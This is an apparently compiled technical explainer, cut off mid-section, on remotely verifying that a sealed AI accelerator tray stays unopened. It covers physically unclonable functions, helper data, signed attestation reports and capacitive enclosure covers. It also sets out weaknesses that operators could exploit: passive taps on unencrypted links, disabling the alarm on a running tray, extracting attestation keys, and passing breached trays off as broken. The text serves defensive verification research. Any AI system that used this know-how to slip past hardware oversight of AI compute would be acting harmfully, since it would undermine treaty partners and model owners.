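# Remote verification that a deployed AI device remains sealed and unmodified

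## What a remote check of a sealed device has to show

Remote verification of a sealed device means establishing from a distance that nobody has opened or altered it since it left the factory. Engineers have worked on the underlying problem for decades, mostly for cryptographic coprocessors, which are small modules that hold secret keys inside protective enclosures. Newer proposals concern AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models. These are harder to enclose because each one draws hundreds of watts, and the heat has to escape through the enclosure. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that much of the research on hardware security deals with low-power smart cards and microcontrollers.

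Suppose a manufacturer builds a tray of accelerators, seals it in an enclosure, measures it and ships it to an operator, who runs it in a data centre for a year. The tray could follow Nvidia's NVL72 design, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes as two boards, each with two Blackwell accelerators, an ordinary processor and two network cards, with liquid cooling piped directly to the chips. A year later, a verifier, perhaps on another continent, has to decide whether the tray is still sealed and unmodified. The verifier can send the tray a message and read the reply, but is not allowed to see the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up). Every message crosses the network of the operator, whom the verifier does not fully trust.

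The sealed tray is hypothetical. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the things that still have to be designed and manufactured. The enclosure also need not surround a tray. Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures around a single chip, a board, a tray, a rack or a whole data centre. A larger enclosure is quicker to develop because it need not fit tightly around a particular chip, but a single breach exposes more accelerators, and something inside is more likely to break and need repair. Operators will therefore often have an innocent reason to open the enclosure. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 accelerators, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware.

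Several kinds of verifier might want the check. A company that owns a model may run it on somebody else's machines. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this controlled deployment. The owner releases the model only to particular sealed devices, on the understanding that the operator can neither extract it nor remove its safeguards. The owner already knows the weights but does not want the check to take them out of the enclosure. A domestic regulator may want to confirm what a company reports about its training runs without collecting its trade secrets. A state that has signed a treaty limiting AI development may want to know that its rival is complying. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to restrain themselves unless they can verify each other's compliance, and that they will not accept verification that exposes their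 models, data or code to theft. For a treaty partner, the check is limited because it covers only declared devices. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that it provides no evidence about activity in data centres without them.

### Same device, unbroken enclosure, unmodified hardware

A verifier checking whether the tray is intact needs to establish three things: the tray that replies today is the one that left the factory, nobody has breached its enclosure since, and the components inside and the connections between them are the ones the manufacturer intended. Good evidence for one of these can be worthless for the others.

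A device can meet some of these conditions and fail others. An operator who drills through the wall and rests a probe on the wires between a processor and its memory has breached the enclosure, but the device is still the same one, and an identity number stored in the chip will still read correctly. If the operator uses the hole to copy a secret key and then withdraws the probe, every component is also unmodified, yet the operator can now forge the tray's replies. The hardware can also be wrong inside an intact enclosure if someone altered a board before the factory closed the lid. Finally, the operator might open one tray and present its untouched neighbour for checking, so that the verifier receives strong evidence about the wrong device.

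A tray is harder to identify than a chip, because genuine chips can be built into a device that no manufacturer ever shipped. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards in this way for use in AI data centres. One remedy they mention is component pairing, in which parts compare identifiers and do not work in a new combination.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 catalogue of verification methods, also separates the two tasks. Inspectors use unique identifiers to confirm that the right chips are present, and separately make sure that nobody has modified them. The catalogue rates the second task as easy "if we have good tamper-evident chips to begin with", but most of the difficulty is in getting such chips.

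### Resisting, recording and responding to tampering

O'Gara and colleagues define the usual terms by how a design affects an attacker. A tamper-resistant design raises the cost of an attack beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers, and a tamper-proof design defeats all of them. A tamper-evident design leaves a trace that lets an inspector notice the attack quickly and cheaply, but it need not stop anybody. A tamper-responsive design detects the intrusion and acts at once, most often by erasing its keys, as some commercial security modules already do. It could also destroy the chip, for instance by blowing fuses.

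The term "tamper-evident" is defined on the assumption that someone will inspect the device, but nobody inspects the tray. A torn seal in a locked data centre doesn't help a verifier who never goes there. For a remote check to work, tampering has to affect something the verifier can receive, so that a reply no longer matches or stops coming. Petrie and Aarne suggest one version, in which each accelerator frequently sends an "all OK" signal and somebody investigates any that stop sending it.

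How much protection a verifier needs depends on the purpose. Petrie and Aarne's report covers FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a proposed add-on that encloses an auditable processor and an accelerator in a secure enclosure. They think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough to verify what accelerators have done, provided that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. For promises about future use, they want tampering to permanently disable the accelerator, since an operator who openly breaks the promise will not care about leaving traces.

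These designs need power to respond at once, even during shipping and outages, so they usually carry a battery. In their position paper *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, Obermaier and Immler (2018) write that the battery adds weight, makes the system less robust, rules out long storage, and can spare only a tiny current, which conflicts with the need for sensitive measurement. They argue that engineers should put more effort into enclosures that have their own fingerprint and need no battery.

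### Fingerprints from manufacturing variation

That fingerprint is a physically unclonable function (PUF), a structure whose random manufacturing variations give a measurable pattern that is very hard to copy. The most familiar kind uses SRAM, a common type of on-chip memory. When the power comes on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1, depending on tiny mismatches between its transistors that no factory can control. A few thousand cells give a string of bits that differs from chip to chip. Engineers call the input to a PUF the challenge (here, which cells to read) and the output the response.

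The response is never quite the same twice. Some cells are so nearly balanced that a change in temperature or supply voltage tips them the other way, and ageing shifts the balance over the years. The manufacturer therefore begins with enrolment, the reference measurement against which the verifier or the device will judge all later ones. In the procedure that *Serial Polar Automorphism Ensemble Decoders for Physical Unclonable Functions* (2025) outlines, the factory reads the PUF many times and takes a majority vote on each bit. The result is the reference response x\*. A later reading is

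x = x\* ⊕ e

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ, and e has a 1 wherever a bit has flipped.

A verifier who compares x with x\* can allow a few wrong bits, but a device that turns its response into a secret key can't allow any. The last step in making the key is usually to hash the response, and a single flipped bit in the input to a hash function causes many wrong bits in the output (*SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor*, 2025). The factory therefore stores helper data at enrolment, which is extra information that the device later uses to correct its response. To make it, the factory picks a random codeword c from an error-correcting code, a set of strings so different from each other that a slightly damaged one is still recognisable, and stores w = c ⊕ x\*. Later the device computes x ⊕ w, which equals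 c ⊕ e, the codeword with a few errors. It corrects those errors to get c, then computes c ⊕ w, which equals x\*.

A toy example has only two codewords, 00000 and 11111. If the reference response is 01101 and the factory picks 11111, the helper data are 10010. A year later one cell flips and the device reads 01001. Combining that with the helper data gives 11011, which is one bit away from 11111. The device corrects it to 11111 and combines that with the helper data to recover 01101. It could also correct two flips, but three would produce the wrong codeword and so the wrong key.

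According to *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026), a code that corrects more errors generally requires more redundancy, circuitry and helper data, and adds delay. It also makes a tamper check less sensitive, because a code that tolerates changes caused by heat and age can also tolerate small amounts of damage by an attacker.

An SRAM PUF is a silicon PUF, which means its fingerprint comes from inside a chip. It identifies the chip but does not detect what happens around it. An enclosure PUF takes its fingerprint from the device's cover or wrapping. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall, whose electrical properties vary from one piece to the next. Cutting the mesh changes the fingerprint and any key that depends on it. O'Gara and colleagues state that SRAM PUFs do not protect the rest of the chip in this way. An enclosure PUF is therefore evidence of an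 unbroken wall as well as of identity, but neither kind of PUF can show that the hardware was sound when the factory sealed it.

### Signatures and nonces

The verifier also needs to know that a reply is authentic and recent. A digital signature shows that it is authentic. The tray signs each message with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the operator changes even one character on the way, the check fails. The manufacturer can share the public key freely because it cannot be used to make signatures. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) already asks for accelerators that sign reports of their own identity and configuration, a practice known as remote attestation.

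A signature alone does not show when the tray made it. An operator could save a valid reply, open the tray, and later send the saved reply to the verifier. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a previously unused random number, and accepts only a signed reply that includes it. A valid reply then shows that whoever answered holds the private key now. It does not show that the key is still inside the enclosure, so the physical protection has to be good.

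### Who might open the tray

How good the check has to be depends on the attacker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-step scale of attackers that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, originally drew up for the theft of model weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts attackers into three tiers by what they could do to a chip in their possession. The two schemes do not match exactly (Ansari's lowest tier is companies evading licence fees or reporting duties), but together they give three workable levels.

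| Attacker | People and time | Budget | Means to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious owner | One person, days to weeks | $1,000 to $10,000 | Mostly flaws in firmware and software |
| Criminal group | About ten professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Reading secrets from power use or radio emissions; brief voltage faults that make a chip skip a check |
| State | 100 to 1,000 specialists, a year or more | $10 million to $1 billion | Opening chips and probing them, rewiring circuits with an ion beam, planting flaws in the supply chain |

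A large company that sets out to cheat belongs in at least the middle row. Petrie and Aarne recall the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped cars pass tests they should have failed. The budgets also make the defender's position look slightly better than it is, because RAND's lower levels describe outsiders who start with no access to their target, whereas the operator has the tray in its own building for a year.

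Attackers differ in how much they mind being caught, as well as in how much they spend. O'Gara and colleagues adopt a distinction between settings where attackers spend little and fear discovery, settings where they spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and settings where they no longer care about being discovered. A remote check can deter attackers in the first two settings. In the third, it can only reveal the violation, possibly after the damage is done.

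The number of devices also matters. Ansari argues that even a state could not plausibly probe or rewire thousands of chips one at a time. The right standard, on this view, is evidence of tampering, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, rather than a tamper-proof device. This argument is persuasive for a treaty partner, who can tolerate a handful of compromised trays. It is much less persuasive for a model's owner, because Petrie and Aarne note that one compromised device may be enough to lose the weights. It also leaves out the supply chain, which Ansari considers the more serious threat from states, because one flaw planted at the factory is present in every tray.

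### Four views of the check

Proposals for checking the tray follow four broad views. The first is that a signed report from the chip is enough. The second is that the enclosure itself should supply the signing key, so that breaking the enclosure destroys the key. The third is that the verifier should probe the closed space by radio and compare the echoes with those recorded at the factory. The fourth is that no device can prove its own integrity, and that seals need to be backed by inspectors and outside monitoring.

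The proposals differ on four questions. The first is whether an operator can breach the enclosure without failing the check. This is hardest to rule out for proposals that rely on the chip's report, since a chip does not ordinarily detect that its enclosure has been opened. The second is whether an untouched tray will keep passing after years of use. This is harder to show for the enclosure and radio proposals, because both depend on fine measurements of an object that heat and age will change. The third is whether the verifier can trust the factory record and the reply. Any proposal that compares the device with its state at manufacture depends on that record. The fourth is what a pass establishes about the model inside, since an untouched tray can still run a model the verifier never approved.

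## The view that a signed report from the chip is enough

Nobody has built the sealed tray yet, but the accelerators that would go inside it are already on sale. They carry secret keys, measure their own firmware when they start, and sign reports for remote parties. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists these features for the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations of its data-centre hardware. The argument for relying on signed reports is that a verifier can start now, without a new enclosure or a team of inspectors, and that the reports contain none of the model's weights.

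A failed check can also have an immediate consequence. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, has published a general architecture for remote attestation, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. It gives the example of a manufacturer that wants to hide a machine-learning model from the customers who run it. The manufacturer ships the model encrypted and releases the decryption key only to a device that passes attestation. Controlled deployment on the tray could work the same way.

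### One attestation, step by step

Birkholz and colleagues divide the work among several roles. The attester, in this case an accelerator, produces evidence about itself. A Verifier, in their narrower sense, checks the evidence and issues a result, and a relying party decides how to act on that result. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the device's ability to measure itself and protect its key. A reference value provider, often also the manufacturer, supplies the values that good evidence should contain. A treaty body could be both Verifier and relying party, while a model's owner might leave the checking to a service run by NVIDIA or Intel.

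The device gets a private key in the factory. NVIDIA fuses a key onto each of its GPUs (graphics processing units), according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). A certificate then ties the matching public key to a genuine device. Whether the verifier should trust the company that signs the certificate is a separate problem.

When the chip powers on, it first runs code that is hard to change, usually stored in read-only memory. Under secure boot, this code checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. The chip also measures the firmware, computing a hash of the code and recording the result. This record lets a verifier identify which firmware ran and reject an old version with a known flaw, even though its signature is genuine.

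Larger systems repeat this in layers. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, the read-only code measures a bootloader, and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel before starting it. Nothing measures the read-only code, so the verifier has to trust what the endorser says about it. Engineers call such a component a root of trust.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining steps for a Hopper GPU. During boot, the GPU derives a second key pair, the attestation key, from its boot measurements and signs the public half with its built-in identity key. The checker sends a nonce. The GPU puts the nonce and its measurements into a report and signs it with the attestation key. The checker follows the certificates from the attestation key through the identity key to NVIDIA, asks an online service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them, and verifies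 the signature. It then reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's reference files for those versions, and compares every measurement with them.

The GPU returns a signed report R = (n, m₁, …, mₖ), where n is the nonce and the m's are measurements. The checker accepts the report if the signature is valid, n is the number it has just sent, and each mᵢ matches a reference value. Tampering can therefore make the check fail only if it changes one of the measurements or stops the chip from signing.

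The nonce shows that the signature is new, but the measurements may date from the last restart, possibly months ago. Birkholz and colleagues leave it to the signer to make sure that old values are still correct. A verifier could get more recent measurements by asking for a restart shortly before the report.

A tray contains several devices that would each need checking. Birkholz and colleagues describe a comparable case, a large network router whose chassis has many slots. Each slot produces evidence about itself, and a main slot collects this evidence, adds evidence about the router's overall layout and sends it all to the Verifier. A tray could use the same arrangement, provided that every part that matters can attest.

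### Keys from a silicon PUF

A fused key stays on the chip when the power is off, so an attacker who steals a switched-off device can try to read it. A silicon PUF avoids this because the chip derives the key again at each start, so it never has to store the key in permanent memory.

Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Teamwork Makes TEE Work*, call deriving a key from a PUF the most common use of PUFs today, but they do not think it makes attestation much stronger. A key from either a fuse or a PUF can leak once it exists in digital form, and whoever has it can forge reports. Their design, Janus, uses the PUF's responses directly in the attestation exchange instead of turning them into a key. In a prototype, attestation took about 5 milliseconds on a server with a PUF attached and about 510 milliseconds on a small circuit board with a PUF built into its chip. They assume suitable hardware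 is available and leave its integration to others.

A PUF-derived key would mainly help the tray during shipping and storage. It would add nothing to the report, because the chip would sign the same measurements with a key from a different source.

### What current accelerators report

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything a check of an NVIDIA GPU can return. The current format has 31 detailed entries, many of which record whether the check itself ran properly, for instance whether the reference files arrived and had valid signatures.

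| Entry | What a good result tells the verifier |
|---|---|
| Hardware model and unique identity number | Which chip answered |
| Certificate status | The chip's certificates are valid, and NVIDIA has not revoked them |
| Nonce | The chip signed the report after the request |
| Driver and firmware versions, with measurements | The software that controls the chip matches NVIDIA's reference values |
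| Secure boot and debug status | Secure boot is on, and the debugging facilities are off |
| Connections to switch chips (optional) | Which data links join the GPU to the switches that connect it to other GPUs |

The list has no entry for a lid, seal, circuit board or case. The entry on switch connections comes closest to describing the device around the chip, but it covers only NVIDIA's own links.

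The measurements let a verifier detect some changes to a GPU's hardware configuration, but only those NVIDIA chose to measure. For example, NVIDIA has warned customers that a legitimate repair to a Hopper GPU, which permanently disables faulty memory channels by programming fuses, changes the GPU's measured values. Drivers older than a certain version did not recognise the change, so a repaired GPU could fail attestation although nobody had tampered with it.

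NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* states that a single GPU of the newer Blackwell generation uses the same attestation steps and returns the same claims as a Hopper one. Intel (2026) now documents a service that checks a protected virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs in one procedure, and lists multi-GPU attestation for both the Hopper H100 and the Blackwell B200. This supersedes Ansari's statement in April 2026 that NVIDIA's confidential computing, the protected mode to which attestation belongs, did not yet support work spread over several GPUs.

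Protected mode can substantially reduce throughput. Schambach and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on an H200 GPU, in both a protected virtual machine and an ordinary one. The protected machine's throughput overhead ranged from about 63% for small batches of requests to 35% for large ones. This overhead applies to all work done in protected mode, so an operator who had to stay in it all year to produce occasional reports would lose a lot of throughput.

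Outsiders also find the system hard to examine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), an independent security study, describes it as proprietary and highly complex. The researchers had to reconstruct how its parts fit together before they could test it. They disclosed their security findings to NVIDIA. A rival state that must rely on the chip's signed report would probably want to look deeper than these researchers could.

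### What the SL5 draft would require

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first draft of requirements for laboratories that want to withstand the most capable state attackers by 2028 or 2029. Its rules for accelerators show what a stronger signed report would involve. Each accelerator would have an identity key from the factory and keep its keys in a dedicated secure element that the host computer cannot read. It would reject firmware without the manufacturer's signature, even if an attacker had full control of the host. Accelerators would authenticate each other before exchanging data, encrypt the links between them, and check a signature on every program they run. The organisation would verify attestations continuously and keep a tamper-evident log.

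Products now on sale do not meet all of these requirements. According to the *SL5 Standard*, Blackwell GPUs depend on a protected environment in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code, but the accelerator should control both functions itself. The draft tells organisations to approach vendors early because such features take years to develop. It leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

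The draft calls for physical protection in addition to attestation. It requires tamper protection around the computing cores, the memory and anywhere else that holds confidential data unencrypted. It also calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-ray imaging and electrical testing. The accelerators would sit in guarded areas where two cleared people must always be present. All these precautions assume that the organisation running the hardware wants to protect it. The tray's verifier has a harder problem because it can't assume this when the guards work for the operator.

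### Devices already in the field

A verifier may also care about devices that left the factory without a PUF. In *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI*, Li and Merchant (2026) surveyed 37 designs for software PUFs, which use software alone to get a fingerprint from ordinary components. They were interested in models that run on phones and other equipment outside data centres, where owners replace hardware slowly.

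Most of the designs use memory. Reading an SRAM fingerprint takes milliseconds to seconds, but it can normally be done only at start-up. Designs based on DRAM, the usual type of main memory, can work while the device is running. One method stops refreshing the memory and records which cells lose their contents first, which takes one to six minutes. Another runs the memory too fast to be reliable and records the errors, which takes 3 to 90 milliseconds. Li and Merchant consider this the most practical memory-based method for a running device, if the platform lets software change the memory's timing.

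Other designs push a processor slightly beyond its limits and use the resulting calculation errors as the fingerprint. One of them, G-PUF, overclocks a GPU while it multiplies matrices. Repeated readings from the same GPU differed in about 10% of their bits, and readings from different GPUs in about 56%. The ideal figures are 0% and 50%, so the fingerprints are noisy but easy to tell apart. Such methods can respond within microseconds, but Li and Merchant conclude that nobody has demonstrated one on an unmodified commercial processor.

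The bigger difficulty for remote verification is that the tray's operator controls the software. Li and Merchant point out that an attacker who controls the operating system, firmware or drivers may be able to query the PUF repeatedly, change its voltage or timing, replay old responses, or alter the enrolment and helper data. Enrolment would also have to take place after the operator had received the device, so any earlier tampering would become part of the reference. Software PUFs look useful for an owner who wants to stop thieves from copying a model to another machine, but they offer little to a verifier who distrusts the operator.

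### What the chip cannot sense

The main objection to relying on the signed report is that it covers the chip's identity and firmware, but the operator can tamper with everything around the chip. Suppose the operator opens the tray, adds a component that records traffic on the circuit board, and closes the lid. The GPU still has its key, its firmware is unchanged, and its measurements match the reference values, so it signs an accurate report and the tray passes.

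Attesting more components would narrow this gap but not close it. If every processor, switch and network card in the tray produced evidence, the verifier could notice that one was missing or had been replaced. An added component that only listens would produce no evidence, and the verifier would not know to request any.

How much this matters depends on what travels unencrypted between the chips. In one of its multi-GPU modes for Hopper, NVIDIA removed encryption from the links between GPUs to improve performance, and extended attestation to the configuration of the switches. A verifier can therefore confirm that the switches have the right settings, but not that nobody has attached anything to the links, so the case has to protect the data on them.

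The attestation key is exposed to whoever holds the device. Researchers with physical access have extracted attestation keys from commercial processors. Revoking a stolen key's certificate helps only after someone discovers the theft.

A verifier can limit the damage from a stolen key. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish between accepting any device that a manufacturer vouches for and accepting only particular devices whose keys the verifier already holds. Under the stricter policy, someone who stole a chip's key could impersonate only that chip, rather than any chip of the same type. But they recommend narrowing trust partly because physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier might trust a device on its own premises but not one that belongs to somebody else, as the tray always does.

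### Which physical attacks NVIDIA claims to cover

NVIDIA does claim some physical protection. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that encrypting the link between the main processor and the GPU guards against physical attacks on that link. Both chips must support the feature, and any switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through. Otherwise, software can encrypt the data before it crosses the link. An operator who tapped the link should see only encrypted data.

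The protection does not appear to extend inside the chip package. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a weaker source because it is a set of unofficial technical notes, lists opening the package and probing the memory inside it as out of scope. The *SL5 Standard*, citing NVIDIA's own papers, states more broadly that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. That statement leaves out the encrypted link, but it fairly describes attacks on the chip itself.

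Nertney and Mandakolathur also claim that hardware vendors give customers ways to detect any meaningful modification during shipping. The methods they describe for GPUs, the fused key and secure boot, would expose a counterfeit chip or altered firmware, but not an extra component on the board next to a genuine GPU. They mention restricted entry and vetted technicians as part of securing a data centre. These measures are reasonable for a customer who trusts the building's owner and fears hackers or a rogue administrator.

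Ansari thinks remote attestation using existing commercial technology is a near-term prospect, but that a version able to resist states with physical access still needs research and development. Ansari calls the gap between the two substantial but narrowing. The signed report may already be enough for a model's owner who trusts the data centre's staff and worries about its software. A treaty partner has no reason to trust the people with physical access to the tray, so it needs evidence about the enclosure that the chip cannot supply.

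## The view that the enclosure itself should supply the key

A chip can still sign valid reports after someone opens the case, because its signing key does not depend on the case. With an enclosure PUF, the device needs the fingerprint of its unbroken cover to unlock the key. If somebody cuts the cover, the key stays locked and the verifier stops receiving valid reports, even if nobody noticed the intrusion at the time.

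### From battery-backed meshes to covers with a fingerprint

Engineers first protected circuit boards with conductive meshes that a powered circuit monitored continuously. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, a 2019 paper by Immler, Obermaier and colleagues on a cover without a battery, describes two commercial examples. IBM's module has a polymer wrapping under hard, opaque resin. The wrapping is printed with tracks that are at most 300 micrometres apart on the most sensitive layer. A circuit inside continuously measures the tracks' electrical resistance and erases the keys if a track breaks. It keeps the keys in memory that needs power to hold its contents. HP's Atalla module had a coarser mesh, with tracks 1 millimetre wide, and ten batteries.

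The battery makes such modules awkward to ship. The factory has to arm the alarm before shipping, and conditions in transit can be hotter, colder and rougher than in the server room. To avoid false alarms, manufacturers typically send the modules by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs. IBM specifies its module for operation only between 10 and 35 °C.

The coating PUF, which Tuyls and colleagues published in 2006, was an early way to do without the battery. A coating full of randomly arranged particles covers the chip, and the chip derives a key from the coating's capacitance (its ability to store electric charge). Anyone who scrapes off the coating to reach the chip destroys the key. But the coating protects only what lies directly beneath it. A manufacturer would have to order specially coated versions of every chip on a board, and the wiring between the chips would still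 be exposed.

In 2018 several of the engineers behind the 2019 cover, together with Matthias Hiller, extended the idea to a whole circuit board by wrapping it in a capacitive envelope. The envelope measures 18.5 by 9 centimetres and is about 0.3 millimetres thick, according to Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022) in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*. It needed a customised manufacturing process, whereas the 2019 cover uses flexible printed circuit board, a standard commercial product. The 2019 cover lies over the top of the electronics, with a similar cover underneath. Immler and colleagues measured 115 top covers, each 14 centimetres square.

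A device without a battery can sit switched off in a warehouse and still test its cover when it next starts. As with a silicon PUF, no readable key stays in memory while the power is off. The measurement can also be more sensitive than a battery would allow, since the 2019 circuit draws about 175 milliamps and would drain a 2,000 milliamp-hour battery in half a day. However, a switched-off device cannot erase its keys when someone drills through the cover, so the protection depends entirely on the hole changing the fingerprint enough.

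### From the mesh to a signed reply

The cover contains two layers of copper tracks, each track 100 micrometres wide, with a plastic film 12 micrometres thick between the layers. Sixteen transmitting electrodes wind across one layer and sixteen receiving electrodes across the other. Each transmitter overlaps each receiver at about 1,800 squares, which together act as one capacitor, so the cover has 16 × 16 = 256 capacitors. Manufacturing leaves the tracks slightly uneven in size and roughness, so the capacitances differ from cover to cover. Grounded copper layers shield the mesh on both sides, and removing part of the shield spoils the measurement.

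Immler and colleagues chose capacitance over resistance partly because it is harder to fake. An attacker could measure a resistive track, cut it and put a matching resistor in its place. The capacitances involved are so small that almost anything the attacker attaches will disturb them.

Each capacitor measures about 50 picofarads, but the random part is less than 0.3% of that. To isolate it, the circuit drives two neighbouring transmitters with opposite sine waves and measures the current I that arrives at one receiver:

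I = −jωV · ΔC

Here ω is the angular frequency of the waves, V is their amplitude, ΔC is the difference between the two capacitances, and j marks a quarter-cycle shift between voltage and current. Equal capacitances would cancel, so only their difference contributes to the current. Eight transmitter pairs and sixteen receivers give 8 × 16 = 128 differences, called differential nodes. The device subtracts from each node the average for its transmitter pair, which removes a layout bias and most of the drift due to temperature.

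The device then quantises these continuous values by dividing the range of possible values into equal intervals and replacing each value with the symbol for its interval. Narrower intervals distinguish covers better, but noise then pushes more readings into the wrong interval.

Helper data reduce those errors. At enrolment the factory stores how far each value lies from the centre of its interval. Suppose the intervals are 3.4 femtofarads wide (a femtofarad is a thousandth of a picofarad) and a node measures 4.4. It falls in the interval from 3.4 to 6.8, whose centre is 5.1, so the stored offset is −0.7. A later reading of 3.2 would fall in the interval below, but subtracting the offset gives 3.9, which is in the original interval.

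Such offsets can leak a little, because values near the middle of a bell curve are more common and an offset may therefore hint at its interval. Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, adopt an earlier remedy. Instead of a distance, the factory stores

w = (F(x) − F(q)) / p

where F(x) is the probability that a node's value is at most x, q is the lower edge of the interval, and p is the probability of landing anywhere in it. Whichever interval the value came from, w is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it reveals nothing about the symbol.

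The device then corrects the symbols that are still wrong with a second set of helper data, as an SRAM PUF does with its bits, and hashes the result into a key. The usual target, according to Maringer and Hiller, is a failure rate below one in a million, or even one in a billion, so that the PUF hardly affects the reliability of the whole system.

At the factory, the device uses this key to encrypt its sensitive data, which on the tray would include the signing key, and stores the result in ordinary permanent memory. The factory then discards the PUF key, and the device derives it again at each start. The system that Immler and colleagues built also combines the cover's key with a secret held in a chip, so replacing either the cover or the chip would give the wrong result. This helps to show both that the enclosure is unbroken and that the tray is still the same device.

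Once the signing key is unlocked, the tray can sign the verifier's nonce. In symbols, with s for the corrected symbols, E for the encrypted signing key and n for the nonce:

K = hash(s), sk = decrypt(K, E), reply = sign(sk, n)

The 2019 prototype can perform cryptographic operations for the computer it protects without releasing the keys, but the paper does not discuss remote verification. Petrie and Aarne address this for AI hardware, pointing out that an intruder without the PUF key could not sign attestation certificates.

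While the device is running, the same electrodes serve as an alarm. The circuit continuously checks for cut or shorted tracks, and compares each node's reading with its start-up value and its previous reading. It also checks whether any of the 256 full capacitances differs from their average by more than about 15%. An alarm erases the decrypted keys and stops a heartbeat signal that the protected computer relies on.

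### Two ways to match the factory value

The verifier could instead keep a table of the factory measurements and have the tray send its current ones. The verifier could then see which nodes have changed and by how much, follow slow drift over the years, and decide how much change to accept. Immler and colleagues found that the full capacitances also allow a rough estimate of where somebody drilled.

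The 2019 cover has only one fingerprint, so anyone who records the 128 values the tray sends can send them again. Encrypting the values hides them on the network, but the tray then needs an encryption key. If that key sits in a chip that works whether or not the cover is intact, an intruder can use it to send the old values. Anyone who steals the verifier's table can also imitate the tray, so two treaty partners who distrust each other would not want to share the table.

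A fingerprint that depended on the verifier's challenge would avoid some of this, because the verifier could use each challenge only once. Immler and colleagues have a concept for such a cover, in which the challenge determines which pieces of the mesh the circuit combines for a measurement, but their prototype does not include it.

Proving possession of the derived key avoids sending the fingerprint at all.

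| | Sending the raw response | Proving possession of the key |
|---|---|---|
| The tray sends | 128 values or symbols | A signature over the nonce |
| The verifier stores | A secret table for each tray | A public key for each tray |
| The tray stores | Whatever it needs to authenticate the message | Helper data and the encrypted signing key |
| A leaked record lets a thief | Imitate the tray | Only check its signatures |
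| A failure reveals | Which nodes changed, and how far | That the tray could not produce a valid signature |

The second method is better suited to an untrusted operator, but it gives the verifier very little information. A cover that has aged slightly too much and a cover with a hole in it both produce the wrong key. The error-correcting code inside the tray also fixes in advance how much change is acceptable. A tray could include in each signed reply the number of symbols it corrected, which would give the verifier warning of drift without revealing the fingerprint.

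### How often to check, and what silence means

A valid reply shows that the signing key is available now, but the secret that unlocked it was read from the cover when the tray last started. Since then, the verifier has relied on the alarm. An intruder who disabled the alarm on a running tray would find the signing key already unlocked, and the tray would keep passing verification. The verifier could reduce this risk by asking the tray at unpredictable times to erase its keys and derive them again from the cover. Measuring the cover takes less than half a second, but the designers would have to ensure that the accelerators could keep working in the meantime.

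Infrequent checks can still detect a hole in the mesh. A check in December can find one made in June, provided that the intruder has neither repaired the mesh nor stolen the key. More frequent checks let people react sooner. A model's owner might want a reply from the device every few minutes because copying the weights could be quick, while a treaty partner concerned with months of training could probably accept one a day.

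A breached tray loses its key, so it cannot sign a message reporting the breach. A remote verifier would see only a missing or invalid signature, which could also result from a dead network card or a power cut. For the "all OK" signals that Petrie and Aarne propose, the verifier and the operator would have to agree beforehand how many missed signals count as a failure and who investigates. Without such a rule, the operator could open a few trays and claim they were broken. Petrie and Aarne's threat models include a company that tampers with only a small number of devices, which it can plausibly report as lost. A treaty could address this danger by limiting the share of trays that may stop signalling without explanation.

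They also describe accelerators that stop working unless they periodically receive a licence. If the issuer renewed licences only for trays that had replied correctly, a tray that didn't reply would eventually shut down, whatever the reason for its silence. It could keep running until its licence expired, perhaps for three months. Shorter licences would shorten this delay but burden honest operators more. The arrangement also fails if the intruder can disable the component that checks the licence.

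### How much secrecy the 2019 cover holds

The key's strength depends on how unpredictable the fingerprint is, which engineers measure in bits of entropy. Each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities a guesser faces.

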